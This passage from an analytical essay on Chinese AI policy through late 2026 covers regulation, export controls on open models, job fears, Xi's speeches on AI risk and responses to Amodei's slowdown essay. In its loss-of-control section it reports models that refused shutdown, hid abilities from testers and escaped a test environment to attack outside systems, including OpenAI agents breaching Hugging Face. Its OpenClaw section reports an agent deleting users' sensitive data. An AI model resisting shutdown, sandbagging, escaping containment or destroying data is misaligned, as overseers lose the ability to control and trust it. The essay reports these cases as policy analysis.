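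A larger difficulty is that the crackdown fell on a lender, an online marketplace and a ride-hailing service, while information controls were imposed on a separate timetable. Beijing changed its treatment of big companies far more than its treatment of political content. The algorithm rules took effect in March 2022, after the easing that Zhang describes had begun. In early 2023, when Beijing was anxious to catch up, the authorities told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and that summer Apple removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders.

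Zhang's model has a different weakness. It predicts a crackdown but not its timing, and "something really bad" could describe almost any trigger. Yukyung Yeo makes a similar point in a *Pacific Affairs* review of *High Wire*, leaving the conditions for a turn in AI policy to future research. Because Xi has long emphasized cybersecurity, Yeo also doubts Zhang's argument that American caution about regulating AI would restrain Beijing.

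### Courting and guarding DeepSeek

In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma, and state media broadcast a handshake between Xi and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The most likely motive was economic, since private investors were wary and a public welcome from Xi was an easy way to reassure them. This fits both Zhang's forecast and the part of Singer and Sheehan's account in which a weak economy restrains Beijing.

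The authorities began supervising AI firms more closely at almost the same time. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening investors before they could meet the company's managers and had told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. Beijing also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

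Nothing had gone wrong at DeepSeek, so these controls count against the idea that Beijing tightens only after a disaster. They do fit the claim that it tightens when it feels strong. But Singer and Sheehan described that tightening as ideological, whereas the passport checks were meant to protect technology and do not restrict what a chatbot can say about subjects such as Tiananmen. A government that saw AI chiefly as an opportunity would have good reason to guard its best engineers.

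The labelling rules issued in March 2025 are closer to the older pattern. Since September 2025, companies have had to mark AI-generated content with a visible notice and hidden data in the file. The main motive was information control, because convincing fakes make it harder for officials to manage what people believe, though labels also help against fraud. The 2023 deepfake rules already required labels, so officials hardly needed new confidence to extend the requirement.

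### OpenClaw

In March 2026 hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to install OpenClaw, a free AI agent. The Economist's *Why China’s government worries about AI* (2026) describes similar scenes across the country. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance encouraged the craze because agents use a lot of computing power, which the companies could sell. Then some users found that the agent had deleted sensitive data. Officials worried that hackers could exploit such agents, which might leak personal information or take over devices. Regulators banned OpenClaw in banks and other sensitive sectors, and within weeks the government asked experts to propose safety standards for agents.

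The immediate motive was cybersecurity, although the episode also increased worries about jobs. Officials acted after the harm appeared, as Zhang would expect, but they moved quickly and limited the ban to the places where a breach would do most damage. This differs from the long delay and overreaction her model predicts, though the damage may have been too small to test the model. An unnamed government adviser told *The Economist* that the Party would put its technological goals first if forced to choose, but a ban confined to sensitive sectors did not force that choice.

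### Limits on open models

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own machines. In April 2026, Sheehan still saw no policy shift against releasing models this way. By July the Ministry of Commerce was talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials also discussed restricting who could fund AI start-ups and treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

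One motive was to protect technology. In April China had ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China. The NDRC, whose rise had marked the loosening of 2023, issued the order, so a stronger NDRC does not always mean more freedom for companies.

Cybersecurity was another concern. Chinese officials feared that Washington might use Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is good at finding software flaws, against China. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) points out that if a Chinese company released an equally capable open model, attackers could use it against China too. Regulators had no standard way to block a model before release or to decide who could use it. The security assessment for chatbots covers services offered to the public in mainland China, not model releases.

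Limits would also put at risk the foreign users that Chinese models have won by being cheap and good enough. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* notes that restrictions could also undermine Beijing's offer of open models to poorer countries. Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI in a speech that July. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium still expected stricter rules on what companies may release. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, thought it unclear whether the talk of restrictions came from worry about the models' behaviour or about leaking know-how.

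On 16 October the government published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of AI for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The draft also covers what DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) calls top-ranked foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build other products. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and paid connections. Less than a week later, a social media account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its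 AI from going global* (2026).

Beijing had consulted companies, published a draft and left the main route to foreign customers open, whereas the announcement that sank Alibaba's shares was a single sentence. It also tightened without an economic boom. Growth in the third quarter was 4.5%, according to China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026). That fits the part of Singer and Sheehan's account about technological confidence better than the part about growth. Neither their cycle nor Zhang's pyramid gives much weight to American policy, but Beijing may have been responding to it as much as to China's own strength. The ministry's talks with companies began around June, the month Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models.

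## What do China's leaders fear from AI now, and would they slow it down?

Xi Jinping rarely speaks about AI at length in public. Before July 2026, he made his fullest remarks in closed Politburo sessions, and outsiders saw only state media summaries. From April 2025 to July 2026, he became more specific about AI's dangers but no less ambitious for the technology.

### Xi's words, April 2025 to July 2026

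On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Most of Xi's speech, as summarised in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), concerned what China should build to "win superiority in the field of AI", including high-end chips, basic software and computing power. One paragraph near the end dealt with danger. Xi said AI offered an "unprecedented" opportunity but also brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and he called for new laws, risk monitoring and emergency plans.

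In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou noted that China's leaders had never before called AI risks unprecedented. The summary also had a full paragraph on safety, when such summaries usually have only a sentence or two. But Xi named no particular risk. Helen Toner, in the same forum, found no mention of language models or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms human experts in almost every field.

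When Xi warned in January 2026 against letting AI "spiral out of control", he praised it just as highly. *Why China's government worries about AI*, an *Economist* article, says policymakers under Xi have come to regard AI as an "epoch-defining technology". The magazine thought Xi had raised a technical loss of control over advanced AI early in 2026, perhaps for the first time. But Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the World AI Conference, describes a January warning about future technologies in general, and dates Xi's first known warning about AI specifically to July.

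Xi addressed the conference in person for the first time in Shanghai on 17 July. According to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he again put the promise of AI before the warning, speaking first about openness and innovation, then about keeping AI "always under human control". In the same passage on risk, he urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far, a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology controls. Arcesati noticed that Xi used the word *shikong*, loss of control, and separated risks inherent in AI systems from secondary ones. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group saw a change of emphasis, because safety used to come near the bottom of leaders' speeches. She thinks Beijing treated the dangers of powerful models as remote while Chinese models lagged.

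Arcesati cautions that "control" in Chinese AI policy may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi used the word in two senses within a few paragraphs of his April 2025 speech. He wanted chips and software to be "autonomously controllable", meaning not dependent on other countries, and later wanted AI itself to be controllable, meaning safe. Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders share many foreign researchers' worry that an AI system could pursue goals of its own.

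### Subversion

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has given the plainest account of the political fear. In an article published in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026, he listed six major risks, beginning with AI "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", as translated in Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

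Chen feared people who use AI. He said "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives" were using it to produce political rumours and inflammatory material cheaply and in bulk, a phrase that could cover both foreign governments and critics at home. He also warned of "cognitive warfare" waged with deepfakes and social media bots, and of foreign spies using AI to collect state and trade secrets, according to *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Bloomberg, in Business Standard, 2026). Machine-written posts can reach millions of people, unlike a chatbot's replies, which reach one reader at a time.

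Minister Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. He expected cybersecurity to become a contest of "AI versus AI", which gave him little reason to hold back China's own AI. He presented risk control as a way to secure the technology's "healthy and orderly development", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

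The article shows that the head of the security services sees AI as a danger to Party rule. It is weaker evidence of how the whole leadership ranks that danger, because his ministry's job is to hunt subversives.

### Jobs

In 2024 Baidu began rolling out robotaxis in Wuhan. That June a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. About two weeks later a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and anger spread online. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports that several influential policy people independently told him the dispute changed how officials thought about AI and employment. He also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by ordering cars and cancelling at the last minute. He found no record of this, but it would help explain officials' strong reaction, since the Party watches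 collective action closely.

Sheehan has also run two surveys of about twelve people who advise Chinese regulators and companies, asking them to rank AI risks over the coming decade. In early 2024 they ranked the risk to jobs sixth out of seven. In early 2026 it came second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of every other risk, including catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific", and a dozen selected advisers can't represent the leadership. In a larger survey by a state think tank, which *The Economist* cites, the share of ordinary workers who worried that AI might replace their jobs also rose, from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

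Officials have responded mostly with guidance. The AI+ plan of August 2025 told them to assess AI's risk to employment, and a voluntary national standard later explained how. In December 2025 Beijing's city government publicised an arbitration ruling that a company could not dismiss a worker merely because AI could do the job. The arbitrator reasoned that adopting AI was the company's own choice, so the company had to bear the consequences. The ruling applied existing labour law and did not create a new rule.

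On 23 October 2026 the State Council's General Office issued guidelines with 18 tasks for promoting employment as AI advances. Xinhua's summary, *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), lists retraining, stronger social security, early warnings of job losses and a mechanism for assessing the risk in advance. It mentions no penalty for companies that cut staff. It also puts the value of the core AI industry in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, above the 2017 plan's target for 2030.

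Fear of unemployment puts growth and stability in more direct conflict than fear of subversion does, because a factory can obey the censors and still use AI to employ fewer people. So far Beijing has tried to limit the harm to workers while spreading the technology. A generous welfare state could protect them further, but Xi has long warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism".

### Loss of control

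Chinese regulators wrote about AI escaping human control well before Xi spoke of it. In September 2024 the standards committee TC260, which works under the CAC, published a safety framework in which it did not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Framework 2.0, the September 2025 version, in which the drafters added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario. They also added a principle of "preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website connected to threats to human survival.

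TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, goes further. It says that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of that improvement will exceed what humans can foresee and control. It cites reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment to attack outside systems. It also calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risk.

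Yet they named innovation as the "first priority" of AI governance. Their list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut China off from chips, so a Chinese official who talks about AI safety may partly mean access to chips. The framework isn't mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow.

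The November 2026 announcement on AI safety was a plan for rules, and China still had no national AI law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The justice minister had promised faster research on AI legislation in March. In July an NDRC spokesman had promised faster progress on the law and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, a report carried by TMTPost.

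Wang did cite several AI safety incidents around the world that year as a reason for urgency, and said a Chinese model had helped to deal with one of them, according to Sina's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标准* (2026). Wang probably meant the July break-in at Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, and Hugging Face used a model from China's Z.ai to analyse the intrusion.

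The table compares what officials have done about each fear.

| Fear | Main response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Subversion | Rules on algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and labels | Binding |
| Unemployment | Risk-assessment standard; October 2026 guidelines | Guidance, plus existing labour law |
| Loss of control | Three safety frameworks; May 2026 guidelines on AI agents; planned AI law | Guidance so far |

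The May guidelines come closest to a rule against loss of control. Regulators told developers to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

Information control comes first among the binding rules, which supports the view that Beijing sees AI as a threat to the regime. But the order partly reflects timing. Regulators already had censorship rules they could extend to chatbots, while capable agents are new. Sheehan (2026) points out in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that regulators later used the tools they had built for information control for other purposes, such as imposing strict rules on companion chatbots. They could also use these tools to regulate dangerous capabilities.

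Chinese companies have started to act on AI safety without a law requiring it. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6% of them. But in the weeks before December, Tencent published an 81-page report that included outside tests for severe risks, DeepSeek commissioned an assessment of whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest model. Thorbecke attributes the change to pressure from debates abroad and, increasingly, from officials at home.

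### The claim that China won't slow down

Many Americans in the AI industry assume that Beijing will pursue human-level AI whatever the risk. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) says he often hears them argue that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does too, and China won't. They conclude that America can't slow down.

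According to Sheehan, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent thinks a China with superintelligence could wreck America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. That would give both countries a reason not to stop, since a government that feared this from its rival, or hoped to do it to its rival, might accept great danger to build superintelligence first. But the argument applies to Beijing only if Beijing also believes superintelligence would bring that much power.

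Sheehan told Thompson that China's leaders care about AI far more than any other technology, but that Xi sees it as a way to improve a huge number of industries. People in Washington and Silicon Valley tend to judge each new development by whether it brings AGI closer, and Sheehan thinks China's political leaders have not adopted that view. He accepts that the two countries are in a real prisoner's dilemma, where each has reason to press on because the other might. But he is sceptical that superintelligence would give either country a decisive advantage, and says nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept.

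Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, thinks Chinese companies are more committed to AGI than most observers believe, and calls himself an outlier. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and other companies have talked to investors about AI that improves itself. He also says Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on safety. If so, they may take less care than their public statements suggest.

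Most of this disagreement arises because Chorzempa is describing companies' ambitions and Sheehan the political leadership's outlook. The remaining question is whether Beijing would stop a company that got close to AGI. Johanna Costigan thought in 2025 that policymakers tacitly supported AGI, but only if it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

The best quotation in support of the American assumption comes from an unnamed government adviser in Beijing, who told *The Economist* in April 2026 that winning the AI race was "life or death" for the Party. The remark is evidence that this view exists among people with some access to government, but not of how common it is or whether Xi holds it. The adviser also didn't define winning, which in Beijing could mean spreading AI through the economy faster than America does. The interview took place before the summer's incidents and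 Xi's July speech.

### Amodei's proposal

The closest thing to a test of Beijing's attitude came on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Within days, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called it "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script".

Amodei had also asked Washington to tighten chip controls on China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models' abilities. He wrote that America could slow down only as far as its lead over the Chinese Communist Party allowed. State media read this as a plan to hold China back first and write the world's safety rules afterwards. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that the official attacks dealt overwhelmingly with what Amodei said about China and barely touched the idea of slowing down.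 In June and July, the head of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had said that safety might require a slower pace, and Beijing had issued no official response. This supports the view that Amodei's comments about China provoked the attacks, although his plan was also more detailed and harder to ignore than the earlier statements.

Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection among Chinese specialists. Some doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that a slowdown could work. A few influential members of the policy community, all unnamed, said privately that they were increasingly worried about the most advanced systems and interested in slowing development as one possible response. Sheehan and Zhuang stress that the wider community is "in no way embracing" the idea, but these remarks count against the claim that China would never consider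 it.

Beijing has rejected a slowdown tied to American chip controls, and would probably do so again. How it would respond to an offer without those controls is unknown. According to China's official account of Xi and Donald Trump's meeting in Shenzhen in November, the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke thinks self-interest is more likely than summits to restrain Beijing, because a Party so concerned with keeping control has little reason to let autonomous machines threaten it.
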